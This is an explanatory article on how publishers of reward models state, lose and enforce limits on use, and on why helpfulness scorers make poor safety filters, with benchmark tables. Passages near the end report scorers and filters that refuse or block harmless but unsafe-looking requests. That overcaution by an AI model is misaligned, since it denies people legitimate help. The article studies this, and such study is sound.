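# Scope restrictions on released reward models: how they are stated, lost and enforced

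## What reward models are and how released ones get reused

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgements and then use the numbers to guide the training of a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many developers also publish the reward model, so anyone can download it and run it on any text.

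Some publishers attach a scope restriction to a released model, which is a statement of what others should or should not do with it. For example, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large* predicts which of two responses people will find more helpful. Its model card (the document that describes a model's training, intended use and limits) warns against using it to detect toxicity. Helpfulness scorers, which are trained only on judgements of which response is more helpful, are the hard case because someone may be tempted to use one as a safety filter. A safety filter blocks, removes or flags harmful text before anyone reads it or trains on it.

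### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models start from comparisons, since a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down a rule for it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected them. Paid workers chatted with a language model about any task that text can handle. At each of the model's turns, they saw two candidate responses, picked one to continue from, and marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped comparisons marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength. They left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition, and when they later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

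Each comparison then becomes a trio: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling on accuracy for older datasets of this kind at 60 to 70%, because the people who label them disagree. (The ceiling is a soft one. Stanford NLP reports 73.1% for SteamSHP-Large on Anthropic's helpfulness test data, leaving out examples too long for the model.)

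To build the reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small layer that outputs one number for the whole text. Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired contests. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other. The loss, meaning the quantity that training pushes down, is for each comparison

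−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the response the person chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and r(x, y) is the model's score for response y to prompt x. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

Stanford NLP demonstrates its scorer on a question from a customer who received 50 pounds of limes from a grocery service instead of 5 and wants to know what to do with them. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities, and the other suggests making lime marmalade. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people preferred the freezing advice, and that a half-trained model scores it 1.2 and the marmalade 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model gives the freezing advice a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, of being preferred, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about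 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would change the model much more. If the freezing advice scored 3 points higher than the marmalade, the probability would be 0.95 and the loss 0.05, leaving the model little to learn from this pair.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1 and the loss at 0.31. As Lambert (2025) puts it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, "only differences in scores matter". A single score therefore has no natural cut-off, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep-learning theory, cautions against reading it as an absolute value. The differences can be quite informative. Bai and colleagues checked predicted probabilities against workers' actual choices and found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated.

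SteamSHP is strictly a preference model, which takes two responses and outputs the letter A or B to indicate the better one. But many preference models can also be used as reward models, and Stanford NLP explains how to do this with SteamSHP. The response to be scored goes in slot A, a single full stop goes in slot B, and the probability the model gives to the letter A is the score. Ranking responses by these separate scores lowers accuracy by only 0.005 compared with showing the model both at once.

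### Two kinds of label

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number can represent everything people care about in a response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among assumptions that often fail in practice. For example, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with different instructions, and the resulting public dataset, HH-RLHF, keeps the two parts distinct.

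For the helpfulness part, workers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with harmful acts such as a bank robbery (a practice called red-teaming), and at each turn they picked the *more harmful* response. A developer who wants a harmlessness scorer therefore has to flip the label, so that the response the worker did not pick becomes y⁺.

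A "chosen" response in the harmlessness part is only the less bad of the two, and it may still be bad. Workers weren't asked to consider harm in the helpfulness part, so a label there doesn't show whether either response was safe.

The parts also differ in size and origin. According to the paper, Anthropic collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons in three batches, with the later batches coming from steadily better models. It also collected about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, all but 2,000 of them from the first and least trained model.

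Helpfulness and harmlessness can favor different answers to the same request. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained a separate reward model on each and give the example of a request about an email that raises a privacy problem. The harmlessness model scores the refusal highest, while the helpfulness model scores the informative answer highest. Bai and colleagues had already found that a preference model trained mainly on one of the two qualities does much worse than chance on the other, so it picks the wrong answer more often than a coin flip would.

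Tanwar and Atanasova report that as of October 2026 HH-RLHF had over 28,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, and that developers had trained more than 501 publicly available reward models on it. That count includes models trained on either part of the dataset or on both, so the number trained only on helpfulness data is smaller, but unknown. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset, found gaps in its coverage and failures in how it conceptualises harm and help.

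### What people do with a released scorer

A single project can use one released reward model for several purposes. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon turned a raw open language model into an assistant using public components. For the last stage, the team downloaded a reward model from the Skywork series. They used it to score three public preference datasets when choosing which prompts to train on, to provide the reward during training on 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts, and to monitor training on a separate set of prompts. They wanted this stage to make responses concise, helpful and harmless, and no earlier stage had explicitly checked final responses for harmful content, so they relied on a general-purpose reward model for part of the safety work. They had some basis for trusting it, since *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark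 used to compare over 100 reward models, gives this one 94% on safety.

Whether a reward model suits a job depends a good deal on how its scores will be used. Some jobs only require ranking several responses to the same prompt. Others require a fixed cut-off score that means the same thing for every prompt.

Best-of-n selection is the clearest example of using a reward model only to rank responses. A language model generates n responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which response is selected.

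Training also uses reward mostly to rank responses, at least with the method Chang and colleagues used, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces each according to how it compares with the rest. Training can still involve cut-offs, though. Their penalty for over-long responses applies only when the raw score is above zero, even though they note that the scores have no shared zero across datasets. In their figures, the *rejected* responses in one dataset average 12.08, while the *chosen* responses in HH-RLHF average −4.23.

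Stanford NLP suggests using SteamSHP to evaluate other models. A ranking of answers is enough for this if the evaluator compares two models' answers to each prompt and counts wins, but not if someone publishes the average score as a grade.

Filtering training data can mean comparing reward scores within each prompt or across all prompts, and the choice tends to be an easily missed line of code. Lambert works through a small case with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives five examples, one for every prompt. Keeping the five highest scores overall takes two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. If the fifth prompt belongs to a topic where scores run low, the filter has removed that topic from the data. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), which describes a method for generating training prompts, reports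 that a single global threshold on reward scores shifted the mix of topics because each topic had its own distribution of scores.

A cut-off is less of a problem when a written rubric defines the scale, which is not the case for Bradley-Terry scores. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes filtering question-and-answer pairs with a released judge model whose rubric runs from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (answers the query without padding) and defines the 4 that pairs must reach to be kept.

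Screening live output requires a cut-off, because the filter has to pass or block each response without another to compare it with. Developers who build models for this purpose train them differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs and a separate safety model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe" one at a time. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) also uses separate models for helpfulness and safety, both of them already released. A Skywork model scores helpfulness, and Llama Guard 2 gives a probability of safety, with the boundary at 0.5. Llama Guard 2 is a guard model, a classifier that its makers built and tested as a safety filter.

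Some publishers don't make that distinction. The card for *reward model deberta v3 large v2*, from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant, lists three uses, the last of which is to "detect potential toxic response via ranking". Ranking is poorly suited to this because one reply always comes last, whether all the replies are toxic or none is. To flag toxic replies, the user still has to choose a score below which a reply counts as toxic.

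The safety section of Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies to the same prompt higher, and *RewardBench 2* tests whether it can pick the right reply out of four. Both measure ranking, so a model could get every item right and still offer no usable threshold for judging a single reply.

The list of uses for reward models keeps growing. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) adds routing work between AI agents and checking a model's reasoning while it is still running. *GRAM-R²* (2025) points to further fine-tuning, where a downstream user (anyone who builds on a released model without having made it) trains the reward model on data for a new task. This produces a new model, and the downstream user writes its model card.

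### Three forms of restriction

A publisher can rule out some of these uses of a helpfulness reward model in three ways, which differ in what happens to someone who ignores the restriction.

The mildest restriction is advice in the model card, such as Stanford NLP's warning about toxicity. It works on people who read and agree with it. Someone who ignores it may end up with a bad filter, but the advice itself carries no penalty.

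A condition in the licence goes further because breaking it gives the publisher, in principle, grounds for a legal claim. A use-restricting licence permits use of a model except for listed purposes. Many releases have no such condition. OpenAssistant released its reward model under the MIT licence, which sets no limits on purpose, so no licence term would have backed even a stern warning in the model card.

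The publisher can also enforce the limit by keeping the model on its own servers and refusing requests outside the permitted use, or by designing the model so that its output is of little use for anything else. SteamSHP comes close to the second approach by accident, because it compares two responses and returns a letter for the preferred one, while a filter has only one text to score. However, its model card, which warns against using the model to detect toxicity, also explains how to score a single response by entering a full stop in place of the second.

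A downstream user can download a reward model that scores helpfulness, run it on any text, and pick a score threshold in an afternoon. Little would stop them from using it as a safety filter.

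## What publishers write about intended use

Stanford NLP opens the model card for SteamSHP-Large by suggesting that readers use the model to evaluate text that other models generate or to supply the reward in RLHF. In a two-sentence warning on the same card, it points out that the model does not predict "which response is less harmful" and tells readers not to use it "to detect toxicity, make ethical judgments, or for a similar purpose".

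### Why SteamSHP has a limit

Stanford NLP trained the model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and on its own Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which holds 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments. Stanford explains on the dataset's card that it inferred these preferences from the comments' scores and posting times. Earlier comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so if a later comment has the higher score, readers presumably preferred it.

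For the toxicity question, the filtering matters more than the labels. Stanford took comments from 18 well-moderated communities, on subjects such as cooking and legal advice, and excluded posts marked as over-18. It kept only comments with a score of at least 2, meaning at least one more vote for than against, so even the losing comment in each pair had some approval. Insults that readers voted down were therefore left out, and SteamSHP had few chances to learn that insults are bad. Stanford gives much the same reason for saying that SHP is not for reducing harm: it "was not designed to include the toxic content" that a good toxicity detector would have to learn from.

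The warning is easy to miss because it comes near the end of SteamSHP's card, under "Biases and Limitations", after two blocks of sample code and a long table of accuracy figures. A developer who copies the code has no need to scroll that far. The instructions for scoring a single response, which anyone building a filter would need, come much earlier and don't mention toxicity. They do caution that scores will almost always fall between 0.8 and 1.0, because the response is compared with only a full stop. The advice about freezing lime juice, for example, scores 0.86. Someone who set the cut-off at 0.5, as one would for a guard model that outputs a probability of safety, would let nearly everything through.

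It's also not obvious what counts as "a similar purpose". Stanford NLP's limit plainly excludes blocking abusive replies before users see them, and plainly allows using SteamSHP as the only reward when training a chatbot, even though the chatbot would then get no direct signal about harm. Deleting low-scoring examples from a training set is harder to classify because it depends on the developer's purpose. Doing it to get better advice is within the limit, but doing it to remove abuse is not. The code may be the same in both cases, so an outsider can't always tell from it whether a developer has kept to the limit.

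Stanford also gives inconsistent guidance. The dataset's card encourages people to use SteamSHP for evaluation, for building reward models, "or for another purpose you deem fit!" This is probably just enthusiasm, and the specific warning on the model's card should take precedence. But a developer who found the model through the dataset would have read this broad invitation before the warning.

Stanford recommends the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF to people who want labels about harm. Anthropic says on the dataset's card that the comparisons are for training preference or reward models and are not "meant for supervised training of dialogue agents", which would teach a chatbot to imitate the responses. It warns that chatbots trained this way would probably be harmful. The warning makes sense because even a "chosen" response to a red-teaming prompt may be harmful.

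Anthropic's warning does not rule out training a harm detector, and at least one developer has done so. The Hugging Face account Ray2333 offers *gpt2-large-harmless-reward_model*, a small scorer trained on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, for "harmful response detection or RLHF". The sample code scores the reply "Go back to jail you scum" to someone just out of prison. Ray2333 reports 73.7% accuracy on the test data. The training data suits harm detection much better than SteamSHP's does, but the accuracy figure comes from comparisons between replies, and the card gives no cut-off for judging a single reply.

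### A heading modelled on warning labels

The practice of stating what a model is *not* for goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper written mostly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019. They were responding to cases such as commercial face recognition that failed on darker-skinned women, where the errors were discovered only after companies had deployed the systems. They proposed that each released model come with a document of one or two pages.

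"Intended Use" is the second of nine sections in the model card template by Mitchell and colleagues, who wanted it to show readers quickly what the model should and should not be used for. In the section's last entry, "Out-of-scope uses", the publisher names technology that people might easily confuse with the model and related settings where they might try it, and if possible recommends something better suited. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys and from the disclaimers in datasheets for electronic parts. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

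By this standard, SteamSHP's warning is right on the main point, since someone might mistake a preference model for a toxicity detector. But the warning is in the wrong place, and it doesn't recommend an alternative, which appears only on the dataset's card. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted publishers to report decision thresholds, the scores that determine which action follows from a model's output. A helpfulness scorer has no such threshold for harm, and a publisher who filled in that entry would have to say so.

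Hugging Face's model card template also has an "Out-of-Scope Use" entry, and newer templates still cover such uses. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), meant for a language model to fill in, covers likely misuses, examples of related technologies that might cause confusion, and suitable alternatives.

### Exclusion, narrow purpose and silence

Publishers of reward models handle intended use in three main ways. Some name a use and advise against it or forbid it. Some state a narrow purpose and don't mention other uses. Others state no purpose, or one so broad that almost any use would fit.

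The difference matters in judging whether a user has misused a model. A user who ignores an exclusion has done what the publisher said not to do. One who goes beyond a narrow purpose has lost the publisher's support for the result, but hasn't disobeyed any instruction. If the publisher set no scope, the use may be bad engineering, but it isn't a breach.

The table below compares SteamSHP and Ray2333's scorer with seven others, the latest from June 2026. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* is the first version of its DeBERTa scorer. PKU-Alignment, a research group at Peking University, released two scorers for training its chatbot Beaver, *Beaver's Reward Model* to make it more helpful and *Beaver's Cost Model* to make it safer. The chipmaker NVIDIA regularly publishes reward models, including *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025)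 and the scorer used to train its language model Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, 2026). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a set of reward models with the RewardBench 2 benchmark, including *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2*.

| Scorer | Stated use | Excluded use | Licence | Safety data in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford NLP, SteamSHP | Evaluating generated text; reward in RLHF | Detecting toxicity, ethical judgements, similar purposes | Apache 2.0 | No, helpfulness only |
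| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa v3 large | Evaluating question-answering models; reward in RLHF; version 2 adds toxicity detection | None | MIT | None listed for version 1 |
| PKU-Alignment, Beaver reward model | Making Beaver more helpful | None | Non-commercial | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset; labels not specified |
| PKU-Alignment, Beaver cost model | Making Beaver safer | None | Non-commercial | PKU-SafeRLHF dataset; labels not specified |
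| Ray2333, GPT-2 harmless | Detecting harmful responses; RLHF | None | MIT | Yes, harmlessness part of HH-RLHF |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-70B-Reward | Predicting response quality | None beyond Meta's acceptable use policy | Meta's Llama terms | No, rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness |
| Allen AI, RewardBench 2 reward model | Research and education | No task named | Llama 3.1 | Mix labelled "Combined" |
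| NVIDIA, GenRM-Principle | Scoring a response against a principle the user writes | None | NVIDIA Open Model License | No, feedback on overall helpfulness |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM | Training Nemotron 3 Ultra | None under "Use Case" | OpenMDW 1.1 | Details left to a technical report |

Only Stanford NLP excludes screening for harm from intended use. The larger version of its model, *SteamSHP-flan-t5-xl*, is listed under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so the warning is advice and not a licence condition.

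OpenAssistant, by contrast, broadened the stated uses of its reward model. For version 1 it lists only two, evaluating question-answering models and serving as the reward in RLHF. With version 2 it first suggests detecting toxic responses by ranking them. Screening replies this way therefore goes beyond the stated uses of version 1 but follows the publisher's advice for version 2, so any fault in the second case lies with that advice.

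PKU-Alignment's cards for its reward and cost models each state a narrow purpose but don't explain how to read the scores. The two cards are nearly identical apart from the model's name and the sentence on its purpose. Both include sample code that scores the greeting "Hello! How can I help you today?", which gets about −11.4 from the reward model and −10.8 from the cost model. Neither card explains that a low reward is a bad sign and a low cost is a good one, or gives a cut-off. A reader who knows about both models can infer from the separate safety scorer that the reward model isn't meant for safety.

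NVIDIA's wording varies from release to release. Under "Use Case" for the Nemotron 3 Ultra scorer, NVIDIA writes only that it used the model in training Nemotron 3 Ultra. It lists the scorer among its downloads as "GenRM used for RLHF". Taken literally, this describes NVIDIA's own use and gives others no guidance. But NVIDIA also declares the model ready for commercial and non-commercial use, so it evidently expects others to use it for other purposes. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026), released that March, has a similar description. The model gives each response a "helpfulness score" and is released under the Apache 2.0 licence.

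GenRM-Principle's stated use is so broad that it hardly limits anything. The user supplies a conversation and a principle, and the model scores how well the last response fulfils that principle. NVIDIA's example principle is "correctness", but a user could enter "harmlessness" and still be within the stated use, although the human feedback in the training data was about overall helpfulness. In the model cards for this model and Nemotron-70B-Reward, NVIDIA leaves developers to check that the model suits their use case and to deal with "unforeseen product misuse".

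NVIDIA fills in the "Use Case Restrictions" entry for *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* with a pointer to the NVIDIA Open Model License, so readers have to open the licence to find out whether there are any restrictions. It can also be unclear which licence applies. NVIDIA puts Nemotron-70B-Reward under Meta's Llama terms on one page, but names its own community licence on *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, the page where people can try the same model online.

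Benchmark results can also suggest a use that the publisher never states. NVIDIA's *New Reward Model Helps Improve LLM Alignment with Human Preferences* reports that Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench and was trained on a single dataset, HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's annotators rated qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A developer could easily take the 95.1% score as evidence that the model works as a safety filter, although the benchmark only tests how it ranks responses.

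The Chinese company Skywork also leads with benchmark results, advertising its eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models by their results on seven benchmarks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to capture "nuanced and sophisticated human preferences" in general. That purpose is too broad to show whether the models are meant to screen for harm. Skywork did publish an exclusion for its earlier reward models, forbidding activities that threaten national or societal security. This rule is about bad intentions, so it wouldn't stop a well-meaning developer from using a model for a job it does badly.

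Some of the most useful wording comes from small releases. sunnycloudhust, in *HH-RLHF Reward Model*, writes that the model is for ranking responses, "not for text generation". This is an explicit exclusion, but of a mistake that few people are likely to make. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* comes closer to the real problem without mentioning toxicity. Its developer adjusted the scores so that

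σ((r_a − r_b)/T)

is a realistic probability that people prefer response A to response B. Here r_a and r_b are the two scores, σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry loss, and T is a number fitted on the gaps between scores. The developer then warns that σ(r/T), the same calculation with a single response's score r, has no such backing. Anyone who wanted to block replies below a "50% acceptable" line would be relying on exactly that second formula. So the warning undercuts a toxicity filter, a spam filter and a quality filter alike, and gives the reason.

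At the other extreme, *Reward model on deberta-v2-xxlarge (1.5B)* was trained on HH-RLHF and other preference data, and its card has a one-line description followed by an unfinished template. Many entries in the template, including the licence, still read "[More Information Needed]", although the file's header lists the licence as MIT.

### How often publishers fill in the entry, and whether anyone reads it

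Many models have no card in which to state a restriction. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had one, with a median length of about 240 words. Most cards would fit on a single page, where a warning near the bottom would be hard to overlook. SteamSHP is an exception, as the card file for its larger version is about 9,400 bytes, compared with a median of about 2,100 characters.

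Estimates of how many model cards name out-of-scope uses differ widely. For *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people check the cards of the 500 most downloaded sentiment classifiers against all 39 entries in Hugging Face's template. The out-of-scope entry was missing from 99% of the cards, and 96% had nothing on bias, risks and limitations. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards for a wide range of models.

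Obscure models alone can't explain the 99%. Only about five of the 500 cards have the entry, so at least about 95 of the top 100 models in Kadasi and colleagues' ranking lack it, and those 100 account for over 99.99% of downloads. The type of model and the strictness of the check probably both matter. Kadasi and colleagues looked for a particular entry in a particular template, and a looser search finds more. For example, *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found that 12 had a section on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse, though a card that discussed only social bias could have counted towards the 12.

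Restrictions are even harder for software to find automatically. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories for about 98,000 Hugging Face models. The field for technical limitations was filled in for 17% of them, the field for a safety risk assessment for 10%, and the field for intended use for none. Many publishers do describe intended uses in prose, so this information probably never reaches the structured field. A company that checked its models by scanning such inventories would miss Stanford NLP's warning.

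These studies cover models in general, and none gives a rate for reward models. The nine scorers in the table can't supply one, because they are too few and were chosen deliberately. According to the review in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), publishers mostly document a model's details, training data and intended use, and are much weaker on its limitations and on how they evaluated it. Publishers would then be more likely to state a narrow purpose than to exclude uses explicitly, as is the case for the reward models here. Developers who build on a released model often document even less.

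When publishers do fill in the entry, their statements tend to be general. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) sorted such statements by theme. Typical statements say that a model wasn't trained to give factual accounts of people or events, that it isn't for safety-critical systems, or that nobody should use it in a product without assessing the risks. The last example, from the card for the language model Falcon-180B, would apply to almost any model. Stanford NLP's warning is unusual because it names a specific task that users might be tempted to try and explains why the model isn't suited to it.

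It is much less clear whether users read any of this, because these studies examine what publishers write, not what visitors look at. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Kadasi and colleagues report that people often choose models by downloads, likes or recency, and that popularity is at best weakly related to performance. They also found that better-documented models tend to be more popular, but this may only mean that well-known organisations have the staff to write good cards and the name to attract users. *Learning From the Best* found that the documentation features most closely tied to popularity are those that help people understand a model, try it out, trace it to related work and cite it. The study did not measure limits on use separately.

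Readers also have some reason to distrust what the cards say. Kadasi and colleagues tested the sentiment models themselves and concluded that about 88% of publishers had overstated performance on their cards. Developers can skip the card altogether. OpenAssistant's sample code downloads and loads its reward model by name, so anyone who gets the name from a leaderboard or a colleague's script can run the model without opening the page where a warning would be.

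## How helpfulness scores behave on harmful content

Helpfulness scorers have two problems as safety filters. Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, in which case no single cut-off separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Helpfulness scorers also usually rate a harmful answer higher than a refusal of the same request.

### Why a ranking doesn't supply a cut-off

The first problem comes from the training loss. Take a reward model r(x, y) and make a second one from it by adding an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the response y:

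r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

In every training comparison both responses answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels:

r′(x, y⁺) − r′(x, y⁻) = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this gap, so the two models have the same loss on every comparison, however many are collected. The function c can be anything. It could add 5 to every score on a chemistry question and subtract 5 from every score on a cooking question, and both models would still fit the preference data equally well.

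Suppose one user asks how to break into a neighbour's email account and another asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. The table gives invented scores from two reward models. Both models score the better response to each prompt 1 point above the worse one.

| Prompt and response | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Email account: refusal | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Email account: working instructions | 2.0 | −1.0 |
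| Video game: useful tips | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Video game: refusal | −0.5 | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 1, the first model passes the break-in instructions and blocks the gaming tips. Any cut-off high enough to block the instructions also blocks the tips. The second model adds c(x) to the first model's scores, with c(x) = −3 for the email prompt and +1 for the game prompt. A cut-off of −0.5 then blocks the instructions and passes everything else. Only the second model can filter these responses correctly, even though both models rank each pair correctly and have a loss of 0.31 on each pair.

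In practice, a single network scores all the prompts, and its starting weights and training history push the offsets towards some pattern rather than leaving them random. That pattern may happen to suit a filter, but the comparisons don't guarantee this, so a developer would have to test for it.

With one common type of scorer, evaluators leave part of the offset out on purpose. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the finished model can then double as one. Lambert and colleagues give its implied reward as

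r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β is a constant. Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, that evaluators can omit this term when they compare responses. Omitting it does not change the ranking of responses to the same prompt, but it shifts the scores for each prompt by a different and unknown amount.

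A developer can still choose a cut-off by looking at the scores, as *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) does with limits of −3 for harmful responses and −2 for helpful ones. A cut-off chosen this way is reliable only to the extent that the conditions of use match those it came from. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a more careful procedure for best-of-n selection. The researchers generated 150 responses to each of 500 film-review prompts and derived cut-offs from the scores on the prompts where fewer than 5% of responses were likely to be good. With the same scorer, the right cut-off nearly tripled, from 0.260 for a choice among 4 responses to 0.748 for a choice among 32. An increase makes sense, since the best of 32 poor responses tends to outscore the best of 4.

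SteamSHP scores a single response by comparing it with a full stop. This gives all prompts the same reference point, which makes the scores somewhat less arbitrary, but nearly any response is more helpful than a full stop, so scores fall between 0.8 and 1.0. Working instructions for breaking into an email account would presumably also be rated much more helpful than a full stop. Stanford NLP suggests normalising the probability, but this only spreads the scores out without changing their order.

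A refusal would be a more informative reference than a full stop, because the score would then show whether the model rates a response above declining to answer. Good measurements of this comparison exist.

### What helpfulness scorers prefer

Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench, from 2024, includes a safety section with 740 pairs of responses. Guessing gets 50% of them right.

The section has five sets of prompts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the first two, which each hold 100 prompts that try to elicit dangerous or offensive responses. The right choice for these is a refusal, and the wrong choice is a reply from an "uncensored" chatbot. The researchers checked those replies by hand for harmful content. XSTest, a collection made to catch over-cautious chatbots, supplies the next two sets, with 154 prompts that deserve a refusal and 250 harmless ones that only look unsafe. The last set has 136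 prompts from Do Not Answer, a collection of questions that a responsible chatbot should decline. For these, the right choice is a harmless answer and the wrong choice is one flagged as harmful.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of six scorers got right, according to Lambert and colleagues. ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model from the RLHFlow project, had the highest safety average on the benchmark at the time.

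| Scorer | Dangerous | Offensive | Should refuse | Should respond | Do Not Answer | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 3.0 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 88.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| SteamSHP-Large | 8.0 | 2.0 | 17.5 | 89.2 | 12.5 | 28.1 |
| PKU-Alignment, reward model | 3.0 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 78.8 | 19.1 | 29.4 |
| PKU-Alignment, cost model | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 35.2 | 76.5 | 81.8 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa version 2 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 76.6 | 83.2 | 40.4 | 75.1 |
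| ArmoRM | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 92.2 |

SteamSHP-XL, the larger version, ranked the refusal higher on only 3 of the 100 dangerous prompts and 3 of the 100 offensive ones. Random choice would have been right about 50 times in each set, so the model must be detecting a difference between the two responses and consistently favouring the wrong one. It favours the response that does what the user asked, which also explains its 88% accuracy on harmless prompts that look unsafe, where complying is correct.

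This is roughly what Stanford NLP trained the model to do. A refusal doesn't help someone who wants instructions for a crime, so a model that predicts helpfulness to that person should score the instructions higher. The training data also contained little that would teach the model to make an exception for harmful requests.

Reversing the score, so that a high value is treated as a sign of harm, would detect whether a response complies with the request rather than whether it is harmful. Because the errors are so consistent, the reversed score would be right on 97% of the dangerous prompts and 97% of the offensive ones. But it would be right on only 12% of the harmless prompts that look unsafe, because it would prefer a refusal there too. A filter built on it would block useful answers along with dangerous ones.

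The preference for compliance is weaker when neither response is a flat refusal. SteamSHP-XL gets 38.4% right on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's test data, where both responses come from the same kind of chatbot and may differ only slightly. This is worse than guessing but far above 3%.

PKU-Alignment made a reward model to improve Beaver's helpfulness and a cost model to improve its safety. The reward model gets 29.4% on safety, and the cost model gets 81.8%. Their model cards are almost identical, so a developer who downloaded the wrong one would get close to the opposite behaviour with little warning.

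The cost model isn't an obvious choice for a filter either, because it scores a refusal above a proper answer on about 65% of the harmless prompts that look unsafe. Its average score doesn't show this because 490 of the 740 pairs favour the cautious response, so a scorer can do well overall while favouring refusals of many legitimate requests. Lambert and colleagues found the same pattern in several chat models they tested as scorers, including Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, which got 93% on dangerous prompts but 41.6% on the harmless ones.

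### An experiment on training data

The scorers in RewardBench differ in size, design and training, so the results don't isolate the effect of helpfulness labels. Tanwar and Atanasova isolated that effect in a controlled experiment. They took six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, and trained three versions of each as a reward model, one on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness part and one on both. Only the training data differed between the versions. They trained each version with three random seeds, which made 54 reward models.

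They then tested all 54 on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Guessing gets 50% on every test except RewardBench 2, where it gets 25% because the scorer has to pick the right response from four.

| Test | Helpful-only | Mixed | Harmless-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, dangerous | 0.22 | 41.56 | 95.78 |
| RewardBench, offensive | 18.67 | 87.00 | 99.00 |
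| RewardBench, should refuse | 11.51 | 86.08 | 98.67 |
| RewardBench, should respond | 91.36 | 63.91 | 5.76 |
| RM-Bench, should refuse | 8.31 | 83.96 | 97.39 |
| RM-Bench, should respond | 91.72 | 57.84 | 11.56 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 11.09 | 33.41 | 69.68 |

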